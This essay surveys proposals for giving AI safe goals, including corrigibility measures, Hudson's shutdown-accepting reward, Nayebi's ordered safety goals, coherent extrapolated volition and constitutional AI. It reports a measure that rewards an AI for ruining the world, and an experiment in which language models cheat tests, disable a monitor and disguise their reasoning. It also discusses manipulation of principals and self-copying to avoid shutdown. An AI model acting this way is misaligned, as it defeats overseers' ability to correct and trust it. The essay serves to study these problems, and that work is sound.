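In November 2025, about 17 months after publishing the measure, Harms announced that it gives an AI a reason to ruin the universe. The formula subtracts a baseline, so the AI can raise its score by making the baseline worse.

Harms had expected this to be safe, but he overlooked outcomes that are terrible by almost any values. He thought that an AI couldn't make the baseline outcomes bad by *v* in particular, because they depend on *v′* and *v* only determines their score. Suppose the AI can compare the principal's order with what she really wants. It does what she ordered if the two differ and ruins the world if they match. A ruined world scores −100 whatever her values are.

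| What the AI does | Matching score | Baseline | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves pizza | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Serves what she orders | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Serves her order if it isn't what she wants, and otherwise ruins the world | −49.5 | −100 | 50.5 |

In the baseline, she always acts on her real values, so the AI always ruins the world and the baseline is −100. The matching score also falls, but only in draws where *v* and *v′* are the same. The two terms then cancel, so the AI loses no points by ruining the world. In the other half of the draws, it serves the dish that *v* favours and gains 1 − (−100) = 101 points.

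Real people usually give orders that match what they want, so this AI would ruin the world almost every time. Harms points out that it could easily do so by first making itself incorrigible. The calculation assumes that the AI knows the principal's values and can bring about any outcome, but a measure for superintelligent AI has to be safe under roughly those conditions.

Harms considered two repairs. The first drops the baseline and maximises the matching score alone. In the dinner example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one −49.5. But if the principal's instructions are unclear, the AI has a reason to do whatever most possible values would favour, which might include gathering power for itself. The second draws a third set of values to use as the principal's real values in the baseline, so that they usually don't match her action. This also makes obedience the best of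 the three policies in the example, but it keeps the subtraction and complicates the formula. Harms decided to keep the measure only as a cautionary tale.

Harms had warned in 2024 that the measure "almost certainly" didn't capture what he meant by corrigibility. None of the researchers who read it seem to have noticed that it rewarded disaster, although he says few of them checked the mathematics. The error could have had practical consequences, because in June 2025 Potham and Harms proposed training AIs with a formal measure of corrigibility as the reward, and cited Harms's 2024 work for it. The failure of one formula weakens the case that corrigibility is simple enough to write down exactly, though it doesn't refute the wish in plain words.

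### Whether near misses improve

Harms still thinks corrigibility is the best goal to aim for, mainly because developers who narrowly miss it may be able to correct the mistake. If they try to give an AI human values but leave out boredom, the AI has no reason to help them add it. If they aim for corrigibility and get an AI that is mostly corrigible, it might notice that a certain prompt would turn it against its principals, warn them, and let them repair it. The next version should then be closer to the target. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had earlier described the target as a broad basin, which suggests that an AI starting anywhere inside it would move toward full corrigibility.

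Harms recognised in 2024 that there might also be an opposite tendency, in which an almost-corrigible AI becomes less corrigible as it learns because corrigibility is "anti-natural". He wrote that he didn't know which tendency would be stronger.

Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, agrees that corrigibility would be a better target than human values because it leaves more room for mistakes. But he doubts that developers can reach it by repeatedly finding faults and fixing them. He has persuaded Harms that the picture of a basin is misleading. It arranges AIs by how corrigible they are, but developers can only change an AI's internal numbers or design, and a small change to either may greatly alter its behaviour. A nearly corrigible AI might even need a completely different architecture to become fully corrigible.

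Gillen and another researcher, John Wentworth, also convinced Harms that the warning signs would soon disappear. Harms compares this to fixing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can adjust the engine until the noise stops, then drive the car to check whether the fault is gone. Developers can't safely test a superintelligence this way, because a failure might be irreversible. They may train the AI until it shows no signs of trouble without learning whether they have fixed the faults or hidden them. For example, if training removes every sign but fixes only half the faults, an AI with 20 visible faults becomes one with ten invisible ones.

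Gillen also questions how much simplicity helps. An idea that seems simple to people is useful only if the training process favours it over other ideas that fit the same examples. Yudkowsky raised the same problem about smiles. Harms replies that corrigibility only has to be simpler than the alternatives. A list of human values is more complicated, and he thinks much simpler goals, such as making as many diamonds as possible, would be disastrous.

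One reader of Harms's series argued that disappearing warning signs are a problem with current training methods, not with corrigibility as a goal. That is fair, but the hope that near misses would improve also depended on training, because it assumed developers could reach the goal in small steps. Without that assumption, Harms's argument supports the more modest conclusion that aiming for corrigibility gives developers a better chance of surviving a mistake. Harms now thinks they would need a good theory of how minds work to use that chance. He and Gillen expect that building a superintelligence now would probably end in catastrophe, even with corrigibility as the goal.

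### Making an existing goal accept updates

Hudson takes a different approach and modifies an ordinary goal so that the AI no longer resists changes to it. In one example, an agent has to reach a target on a small board. On the way, it must cross a tile that sometimes asks it to shut down, and a button elsewhere on the board turns these requests off. The method has three parts:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates that costs nothing.
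2. Score each action by the reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. Use this score whether or not the agent actually refuses.
3. Add a small bonus, *δ*, for accepting updates.

The new reward for an action is therefore

*R* = *Q*(action, refusing updates) + *δ* if the agent accepts updates,

where *Q* is the expected long-run reward under the original goal. The agent tries to maximise only this immediate reward and receives it before the action takes effect. It gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future, or by tampering with the reward afterwards.

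Suppose that the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps, and going by way of the button takes six. On the direct route, the agent has an even chance of getting a shutdown request after two steps. With a bonus of 0.1, these invented figures give:

| Plan | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 6 | 6 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
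| Press the button first and refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Press the button first and accept shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

With the original goal, the agent refuses to shut down, or presses the button if it can't refuse. With the modified goal, it goes directly to the target and accepts any shutdown request. A detour to the button would waste two steps, because the score is already calculated as if the agent could have refused without penalty.

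Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't itself place value on which goal the agent has. Until someone requests an update, the agent achieves its original goal as well as before, and no other corrigible goal would make it do better. These performance results assume that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal.

The method has several practical limits. People have to give the AI a real way to refuse them, then rely on the bonus to stop the AI from using it. Other ways of blocking updates must leave the AI worse off, or it may still choose them. To make the AI's successors corrigible, Hudson adds a penalty for building incorrigible ones, but assumes someone has already identified which actions would build them. The method also leaves the original goal unchanged, so a modified paperclip maximiser would cover the country with factories until someone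 told it to stop. Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone tells it to stop.

### Hudson's tests

Hudson tested the method on two small boards. The first had two kinds of shutdown tile, one that the agent should obey and one that it should disable. Agents with the modified goal usually did both correctly, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. The second board was a version of the fruit problem, in which the agent's goal changed if it picked unripe fruit under supervision. The modified goal again came closest to the intended behaviour. A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well overall, but agents with that reward often passed up ripe fruit beside them to pick supervised fruit and trigger an update.

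In a third experiment, three language models had to write code that passed a set of tests, and the only way to pass was to cheat. Hudson warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The table gives averages for the three models:

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told they could disable the monitor | Given the modified goal |
|---|---|---|---|
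| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The modified goal almost eliminated resistance to shutdown but didn't reduce cheating. Hudson intended this, since the method changes only how an AI responds to correction. The monitor still caught nearly all the cheating.

The models received the modified goal in their instructions, so this experiment shows that they can follow such a goal when someone describes it to them. It doesn't show that training would instil the goal. Hudson also didn't compare the modified goal with a plain instruction to accept shutdown, which might have worked just as well.

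### Safety goals in strict order

Nayebi also gives the AI an ordinary task, but adds four safety goals that take priority over it. The AI maximises a weighted sum of its scores on all five. The weights below are invented, but they meet his conditions for a task scored between −10 and 10, if every irreversible step lowers the caution score by at least half a point.

| Goal | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
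|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting | −1 to 1 | 73 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off-switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 | 43 |
| Truthfulness | Saying only true things | −1 to 1 | 42 |
| Caution | Leaving a set of other goals as achievable as before | −1 to 0 | 41 |
| Task | Doing useful work | −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the AI acts without approval, its score for deference falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most it could gain in truthfulness, caution and the task together is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so it always waits for approval. The gaps between the weights make the goals work like a strict order of priority, in which no amount of useful work can make up for breaking a safety rule.

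Nayebi proves that this AI behaves corrigibly in a one-round game where it can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. This partly answers Harms's objection to combining corrigibility with other goals, because a task with limited value can't outweigh the safety goals if their weights are large enough.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. Nayebi's theorem for that case allows for errors in how the AI has learned its goals, and limits the probability of any failure to

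(error) × (margin factor) × (1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + … + 1/*γ*<sup>*T*−1</sup>).

Here *T* is the number of rounds, and the margin factor shrinks as the safety margins grow. The discount factor *γ* is the weight the AI gives the next round relative to the present one.

The theorem also requires every safety margin to be larger than 2*Wγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *W* is the sum of the four safety weights plus the most the task can add. The caution margin is always smaller than the caution weight, and *W* is more than 4.5 times that weight, so *γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1/9. This means *γ* must be less than 0.1. Enlarging all the weights doesn't help, because *W* grows with them.

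The theorem therefore covers only AIs that care less than a tenth as much about the next round as about the present one, and it guarantees very little about an AI that plans ahead. Each extra round also multiplies the bound by more than ten. After ten rounds, the bound is useless unless the error is less than a billionth of the smallest safety margin.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements from 2015 in every environment where the AI can switch itself off or rewrite its reward, and where the reward function mistakenly scores some disasters as good. He presents his separate goals as a way around this result, but the AI still adds them up into a single number, so separating them can't be enough. His later theorems also assume that nobody rewrites the goals.

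If an attacker could rewrite an AI, no general test could determine whether the resulting AI would ever misbehave. Nayebi imagines an AI that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually stops running. A test that always gave the right answer for such AIs could also determine whether any program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi argues that people can still check an AI's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

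### A few values or all of them

Nayebi uses so few goals because of his earlier work on the complexity of alignment. He reports that aligning an AI with people runs into unavoidable barriers when there are too many objectives, even if the agents are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and need only approximate success. He concludes that developers should choose a small set of values instead of trying to include everything people care about.

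This supports the search for a short wish, but even a few values can require a long description. Truthfulness is one value on Nayebi's list, but an AI needs a lot of knowledge to judge whether its statements are true. Caution is another, and it raises the old question of which changes matter. Nayebi accepts that developers would still have to train the AI to judge all five goals accurately, but he considers this an ordinary machine learning problem.

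### Testing corrigibility as the only goal

In 2025, Potham and Harms proposed training language models of different sizes to be purely corrigible and checking whether the larger ones stayed that way. They also proposed having a principal tell a model how to treat customers, then change the instructions to see whether the model gave priority to the new ones. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal and that no AI company was working on it.

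Hudson's language model experiment, reported in an August 2026 revision, is relevant but doesn't test Harms's main claim. The models still had the goal of passing the tests, and corrigibility only changed how they pursued it. A direct test would train some models only to be corrigible and others to be corrigible and to do something else, then compare them under increasing pressure to resist correction.

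### Who gives the corrections

"Let people correct you" doesn't specify which people. A company's AI might have the company as its principal but deal with millions of users who aren't its principals. Harms imagines a user who asks for help setting up a biology laboratory, supposedly to develop a vaccine. He thinks a corrigible AI should ask the company what to do instead of making its own ethical judgement. This works if the company answers quickly and wisely. The AI also needs a way to recognise its principal, and a rule for what to do if two people in the company disagree.

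Harms considers misuse one of the greatest dangers of his proposal, and thinks that a superintelligence should be corrigible only to "wise representatives". Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals for competence and ethical grounding, auditing them, and making them legally responsible for what their AIs do. They also want technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal commands. These limits are hard to reconcile with corrigibility as the only goal. If the AI enforces them, it has a second goal that can override its principal. If something outside the AI enforces them, a corrigible AI might help its principal remove them.

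### What counts as manipulation

Harms thinks manipulation is the hard part of corrigibility. An AI that controls what its principal thinks can let her make every decision and still get its own way. Yet almost anything a useful AI tells her will influence her, so someone has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advice.

Harms tried comparing the principal's values with those she would have had if the AI had done nothing. This baseline causes the same kind of problem as in the example of rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt. If a fraudster would have changed her mind without the AI there, then protecting her from the fraudster counts as manipulation. Harms noted that the AI might even have to manipulate her on the fraudster's behalf, and he called this version of the measure inadequate.

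Nayebi's truthfulness goal prohibits false statements but not misleading selections of true ones. If the principal is considering a shutdown, the AI could give her three true reasons to wait and leave out the fact that would have decided the matter. Hudson's method removes the AI's incentive to take extra steps to prevent updates, but it doesn't stop the AI from manipulating people for other purposes, such as selling them something, if its original goal rewards that.

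### What the principals will ask for

A corrigible AI leaves ethical judgement to its principals, even when they want something harmful. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They classify this AI as not corrigible because it is pursuing something other than its principal's ability to correct it.

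A well-meaning principal still has to decide what to ask for. Potham and Harms imagine one who tells a corrigible AI to maximise her company's profits. The AI asks over what period and by what methods, offers to warn her about harm to others, and reminds her that she can stop it at any time. This makes a badly worded request much less dangerous, because she can see where it is leading and change it. These safeguards don't help if she understands the consequences and wants them anyway. If she asked the AI to make everyone happy, it would presumably explain the electrodes before doing anything, but if she still wanted them, nothing in "let people correct you" would stop it from installing them.

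## "Do what I should wish for": leaving the content to idealised human judgement

A corrigible AI would install the electrodes if its principal insisted, even if she would have been horrified by the request after thinking about it for a week. She could instead ask the AI to do what she would want after that week. This is indirect specification, which philosophers call indirect normativity. The wish gives a way of finding out what is wanted instead of stating it. The EA Forum's reference entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of pointing an AI to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

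In his argument about the burning building, Yudkowsky allowed for one safe kind of genie, which shares the wisher's values and can be told "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". Three years earlier, he had tried to work out what such a wish would mean.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and says that his volition is to have box B, which he would ask for if he knew more.

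Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. Someone who knows where the diamond is could advise him, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A doesn't help Fred. Fred would be disappointed, and he would later wish he had chosen box B. He also wanted "the box containing the diamond", and would have chosen box B if he had known the facts. All of these favour box B, but a strong optimiser could prevent the disappointment and regret without giving Fred the diamond, by putting a convincing piece of glass in box A, as long as he never found out. So it is safer to tie the wish to what Fred would choose if he knew the truth than to how he will feel.

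Asking Fred how to program a safe AI is much harder. In this version he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, so he would have to study for years, and he might write different programs depending on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognise the person who wrote them. But he already has wishes that apply. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to cover the Solar System with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

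Yudkowsky uses three terms for the difficulties:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the AI's program incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he gets one, but complain if he doesn't.

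Yudkowsky advises people to extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too eager to run their lives. Genies need different precautions. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred a genie that warned him about a deadly wish but granted it when he insisted would be little better than shooting him. A purely corrigible AI would likewise warn its user about a deadly wish but grant it if the user insisted.

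### What humanity would want

The full proposal covers everyone. A superintelligence would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They thought faster, which includes thinking better. Fred might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.
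- They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.
- They had grown up further together. The AI should predict how people would develop in each other's company, and not how each would develop alone in a padded cell.

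Under the rest of the definition, the AI acts where the predictions converge and people's wishes fit together. It leaves options open where the future depends on choices that humanity hasn't made yet. It considers only the desires that people would want it to consider.

When idealised wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but one could multiply the share of people by the strength and clarity of their preference. With invented values, the majority might score 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06 and the minority 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09.

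Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing.

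Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this within two days of writing it. He decided that the rules for conflicts were guesses about what would make a pleasant future, and that they might not belong in the AI's starting instructions. At first, the AI would only work out what program humanity would want it to run, which might be something completely different. The procedure could therefore replace itself, along with any rule for settling conflicts.

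His reason is that programmers make mistakes. If they give an AI ten commandments and get three wrong, people may have to live with the errors forever. An AI that keeps working out what people would want can find its own errors, provided that its initial design is good enough to do this properly. If people on reflection wouldn't want their idealised wishes carried out at all, the AI would replace itself or shut down. The Outcome Pump's regret button failed because the man had to reach it, whereas this AI is supposed to predict the regret and act on the prediction.

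### Asking people who have died

A more modest wish would rule out only what people would object to. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead. The AI would know about them from their biographies and would be told, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis specified dead people because an AI could manipulate the preferences of living ones.

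The words "mostly" and "seriously" keep the rule from forbidding everything that one member of the group might have grumbled about. Davis argues that the rule is easy to explain and resembles one of the ways people acquire a moral sense. He also thinks it is unlikely to lead to strange conclusions because it is well grounded in real people's views. He offers it only as a minimal standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving people, not as a guide to everyday decisions. An AI would need to understand people very well to apply the rule, but Davis expects that any AI capable of manipulating people would already do so.

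The rule easily excludes several earlier disasters, because almost any group of admirable people would have seriously disapproved of blowing up the mother or paralysing everyone's face. Their views on things they had never heard of are less clear. Someone who died in 1900 had no opinion on brain implants, so the AI has to imagine explaining them, and the person's answer may depend on the explanation. Davis's wish therefore still needs some extrapolation, though usually less than Yudkowsky's.

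The choice of group also matters. Davis says he would feel safer with an AI guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that worked out ethics for itself. He worries that the second AI might decide, like the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, that humans are vermin. But many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, so a group from that time might not forbid it. Yudkowsky points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A group of them would oppose slavery, but might also forbid an AI to help interracial couples.

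### Asking the designer

One entry in *The Friendly AI Game*, "Don't do anything your designer wouldn't approve of", relied on a single person's judgement. The player suggested giving the AI an emulation of its designer (a working computer model of the designer's brain) that would have to approve each plan before the AI carried it out. The emulation should also reject any plan to deceive it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer.

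A critic replied that the AI might plan ten thousand tiny changes to the world, each harmless by itself, that add up to a catastrophe. The designer can't examine all the consequences, so the AI has to summarise them, which requires knowing which details matter morally. But an AI that knew this wouldn't need the designer's approval. Another player answered with the example of a waitress who doesn't know whether a customer is allergic to peanuts but knows enough to mention that the ice cream contains them.

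That answer works for a single detail that people are known to care about, but combinations of changes are harder to check. Ten thousand changes form about 50 million pairs, and an emulation that spent one second on each pair would need 19 months. Checking every group of three at that rate would take more than 5,000 years. A faster emulation would help, but not if the harm came from fifty changes acting together.

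Another critic imagined a plan containing words that would make the designer approve almost anything. Such a plan might be easier to find than one that solved the world's problems. The player replied that the designer wouldn't approve of deliberately looking for those words. The critic then asked whether the designer would have to approve every step of the AI's thinking, including those that produce a plan. The player suggested that the designer could give advance approval for the AI to make requests for approval. This lets the AI make its first request, but it doesn't settle how much thinking the AI can do beforehand.

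The AI could end up with a manipulative plan without looking for one. Suppose it considers a billion plans for some task, and one in a million has a description that would mislead the designer. The designer would then approve about a thousand plans without understanding them, including any harmful ones. If harmful shortcuts do best at the task, the AI will probably choose a harmful plan from this group. Davis's proposal to rely on the judgement of dead people has a similar weakness. The AI can't change their minds, but it has to predict how they would react to a description of its plan, and a misleading description can make that prediction wrong.

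### Christiano's formal definition

"Would approve" and "if we knew more" are still ordinary phrases that somebody has to interpret. Christiano tried to replace them with mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, presented what he believed was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution, and his forum summary, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. The definition has three parts:

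1. *H* is a mathematical model of one person's brain. The programmers supply brain scans, and the definition specifies a search for a model that explains them.
2. *T* is an imaginary computer with unlimited power, on which the person modelled by *H* can run any program.
3. *U* is a number between 0 and 1 that this process eventually produces, after the person has had as much time as she needs. The AI's goal is to make *U* as high as possible.

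The AI can affect *U* because the person can use the computer to study the real world, including the AI, and base the number on what the AI does. She can also build simulated colleagues and much more intelligent minds to help her.

Nobody has to run this process for *U* to have a definite value. The rules of chess determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play, although no computer can work out the answer for most positions. Players still know that giving away a queen for nothing is usually a mistake. Similarly, Christiano expected the AI to realise that a world full of torture would give a low *U*, even though it couldn't calculate *U*.

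One reader of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* questioned this by replacing the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would tell the unlimited computer to try every possible set of scans until one matched the code. *U* would have the same value as before, and people would still know that torture lowered it, but the AI could learn nothing about the person from the definition. The reader concluded that even with the original scans, an AI might be unable to work out what people can easily guess. Christiano had suggested that the AI could borrow people's ways of predicting each other, or ask them. This is more plausible now that language models have learned much about human judgement from text.

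### What could go wrong inside the definition

An AI that starts out knowing little about what raises *U* may first gather resources to find out. One reader thought it might destroy the world before it learned that people wanted the world preserved. Another replied that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over should also see why it should do so without destroying anything, but this is reassuring only if the AI learns both things at about the same time.

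The person inside the definition might also give a bad answer. One reader compared her to a kidnap victim who is forced to spend the rest of his life on one moral question and gives the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that she would probably start by creating a very pleasant environment for herself and a community to work with. But she might enjoy this environment so much that she never answered the question. Another objection, from a reader, was that building a community whose values didn't drift was far too hard for one person. Christiano noted that she would soon realise she was hypothetical, which might change her views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. She might then tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the real ones.

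The AI might also influence her. If she predicts its behaviour to decide on the number, it has a reason to act in whatever way makes her choose a high one. For instance, it might commit to doing something dreadful unless she does. One reader considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another replied that the process should receive no information from the AI and shouldn't simulate it until the people inside knew how to do so safely. That would help, but those people can't judge what the AI does without reasoning about it at some point. *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection, which Christiano reportedly agreed was serious. It gives no details because the forum had banned the topic, but the replies discuss blackmail and unfair bargaining.

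*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalised how to hand the problem to simulated people, but not the extrapolation itself. That is accurate, but handing the problem over is also the definition's main advantage, since the programmers don't have to know how moral reflection works. They do have to trust the judgement of someone in a situation that no human has ever experienced.

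### Whose judgement counts

Idealising people's wishes may not be enough if the people are bad. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AIs should be aligned with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky hopes that most people wish they were kinder, but he considers a case in which only 20% would care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, because the majority would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the kinder minority. He calls this "a real possibility".

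He still refuses to start with a bill of rights. To explain why, he imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to program in their own morality, and they would give him the same advice. The only advice each side could accept from the other is to consult everyone and extrapolate. This is a good argument for rivals who all think they might be mistaken, but it doesn't apply to someone who is certain of being right, and it doesn't protect anyone if the extrapolated majority is cruel.

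Someone also has to decide who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive at the time and let their idealised wishes settle whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees would have no say in that decision. He considered giving each person a separate wish instead, but an infant's wishes might not include growing up into an ordinary human. He also argued that people could move from a collective system to an individual one later, while a mistake in the rules of an individual system would be permanent.

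As a safeguard, the programmers could appoint what Yudkowsky calls a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted future and can only accept or reject it. But a good future might look horrifying to the judge. A judge from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have rejected it because of how people dressed and whom they married. If the judge says no, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try at least two other procedures. He warns against trying sixteen, since they would then be choosing the future that suited them.

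### Whether idealised wishes converge

Critics doubt that there is a single answer to what someone would want on reflection. The order in which Fred hears two arguments, or his mood that morning, might determine which one convinces him and so affect everything he concludes afterwards. Two extrapolations of Fred could then reach very different conclusions. A questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* added that people's moral views depend partly on the status games they are involved in, and that these games may make many people want to keep their current views rather than reflect further. An AI that respected this wish would have little to extrapolate.

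Defenders reply that the AI should act only where the extrapolations agree. Some add that the AI doesn't need a unique answer. If a thousand extrapolations recommended a thousand different futures, and people today would love to live in any of them, choosing one at random would be fine. This reply is strong because a safe wish only has to avoid disaster. Every extrapolation of Fred might reject the paperclips, even if no two of them wrote the same program.

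People may disagree about what counts as a disaster. Some might see a future that still farms animals as an atrocity, and others might feel the same about a future without their religion. If the AI let every strong objection block a plan, it might be able to do very little, but if it overruled some objections, it would need a rule for deciding which.

### Whether the procedure contains a moral theory

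Any such rule is itself open to moral dispute. *By Which It May Be Judged* describes three people who find a pie at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each get a third, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account. If an AI follows Xannon and averages the three views, including Xannon's own, then Zaire's share *z* satisfies *z* = (1 + ⅓ + *z*)/3, so *z* = ⅔. Zaire gets two-thirds of the pie and the others get a sixth each, so a rule that seems neutral rewards whoever makes the greediest claim.

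The conditions of idealisation require similar choices. An AI could make Fred consistent by reducing his hatred of Steve or by weakening his belief that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky uses Fred's own hope to be a better person to choose between them. But if a man were proud of his hatred and ashamed of his scruples, the same method might extrapolate him into someone who would murder without inner conflict. The AI also needs a definition of "wiser" before it can ask what Fred would want if he were wiser. It can start with a rough definition, ask the improved Fred for a better one, and repeat. The programmers choose the starting point, and Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different results.

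Even identifying Fred's present wishes requires a theory. When he asks for box A, he may want the diamond and be mistaken about where it is, or he may want a box he knows is empty. His behaviour fits both readings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's goals from how well they pursue them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones, while the ones people find reasonable are complex.

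Looking inside the brain might help. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* proposes that the AI find the decision procedure that matches the causal processes in someone's brain and best compresses that person's behaviour. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the AI then combines everyone's utility functions with a social welfare function, a rule for turning individual scores into one score for the group. The theory is explicit, but somebody still has to choose the rule, as with the pie.

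Christiano's definition makes fewer of these choices because it leaves most of them to the person inside it. It still assumes that outcomes can be scored with a single number, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that the definition starts from consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even a complete account of someone's preferences would miss much of what they mean by words like "kind" or "fair". It adds that some values may have no common scale, in which case no single number could represent them all.

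### Whether anyone could compute it

Yudkowsky thinks an AI could estimate how many people would agree with a proposal after reflection, without predicting each person exactly. It might be 99% confident that the share is between 78% and 82%. Predicting a whole population can be easier than predicting one person, as in opinion polls. He worries that a sufficiently detailed model of someone's mind might itself be a conscious person, and that banning such models might bias the results. The MetaEthical.AI proposal avoids the practical problem by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. Bostrom (2014) suggested also looking for less ideal goals, because coherent extrapolated volition may be very difficult to implement.

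A real AI would have to learn what people want while it was acting, which could give it a reason to influence what it learned. If it expected to score higher when Fred was easy to satisfy, it might try to make him so. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, worked out when some types of agents have this incentive and described an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. So this problem may be solvable, at least for those designs, even if the AI's early estimates of what people want are poor.

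### How short these wishes are

"Do what I should wish for" is six words long, but it would be enormous if written out in full. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a record of one brain at one byte per connection would take up about 100 terabytes before compression, and Yudkowsky's proposal concerns billions of brains. The wish can leave this information out because the people already exist, and an AI with a good model of the world needs only a short description to identify them.

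The procedure for getting from those people to their idealised wishes, by contrast, doesn't exist anywhere for the AI to look up. Yudkowsky called it "something complicated" and thought it hopeless to write as an ordinary program, so he planned to teach it to an AI that was already intelligent. The 2017 result about irrational agents also suggests that no very short rule would identify people's goals the way other people do. Christiano's definition shows that a short procedure is possible if somebody supplies a brain and accepts whatever its owner decides in isolation, but he didn't think anyone should use it.

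A wish that only has to prevent disasters needs much less of this procedure. Davis's AI hardly has to idealise Florence Nightingale to know that she would have objected to filling the Solar System with paperclips. If it treats every doubtful case as forbidden, it can avoid most of the difficult extrapolation, although it may then refuse much useful work.

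## "Do what is best for humanity": one-sentence instructions for language models

Yudkowsky planned to teach an AI how to idealise people's wishes. A large language model has already learned a lot from its training text about what people consider right and wrong. Its developers might therefore give it a single sentence, such as "do what is best for humanity", and leave it to work out what the sentence means in each case.

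"Do what is best for humanity" specifies even less than "make us happy", which at least names one good thing, so the model has to supply almost everything. But researchers can try this wish on real systems, which they can't do with the Outcome Pump or an idealised Fred.

### How a written principle trains a model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by rewarding some kinds of answers over others. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices determine the rewards. Constitutional AI, developed at the company Anthropic, replaces many of these people with a second language model that follows a constitution, or written set of principles. It has five steps:

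1. People or a language model write questions that bring out the behaviour in question.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. A feedback model reads the question, both answers and a principle, and chooses the answer that fits the principle better. The developers record how much probability it gives each answer.
4. A preference model learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
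5. The assistant learns to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose the question is whether an AI should copy itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. Answer A is that people should decide, and answer B is that it should if its work is important enough. Given the principle of choosing whichever answer is less risky for humanity, the feedback model might put 80% on A and 20% on B. The preference model converts the difference between its two scores into a probability:

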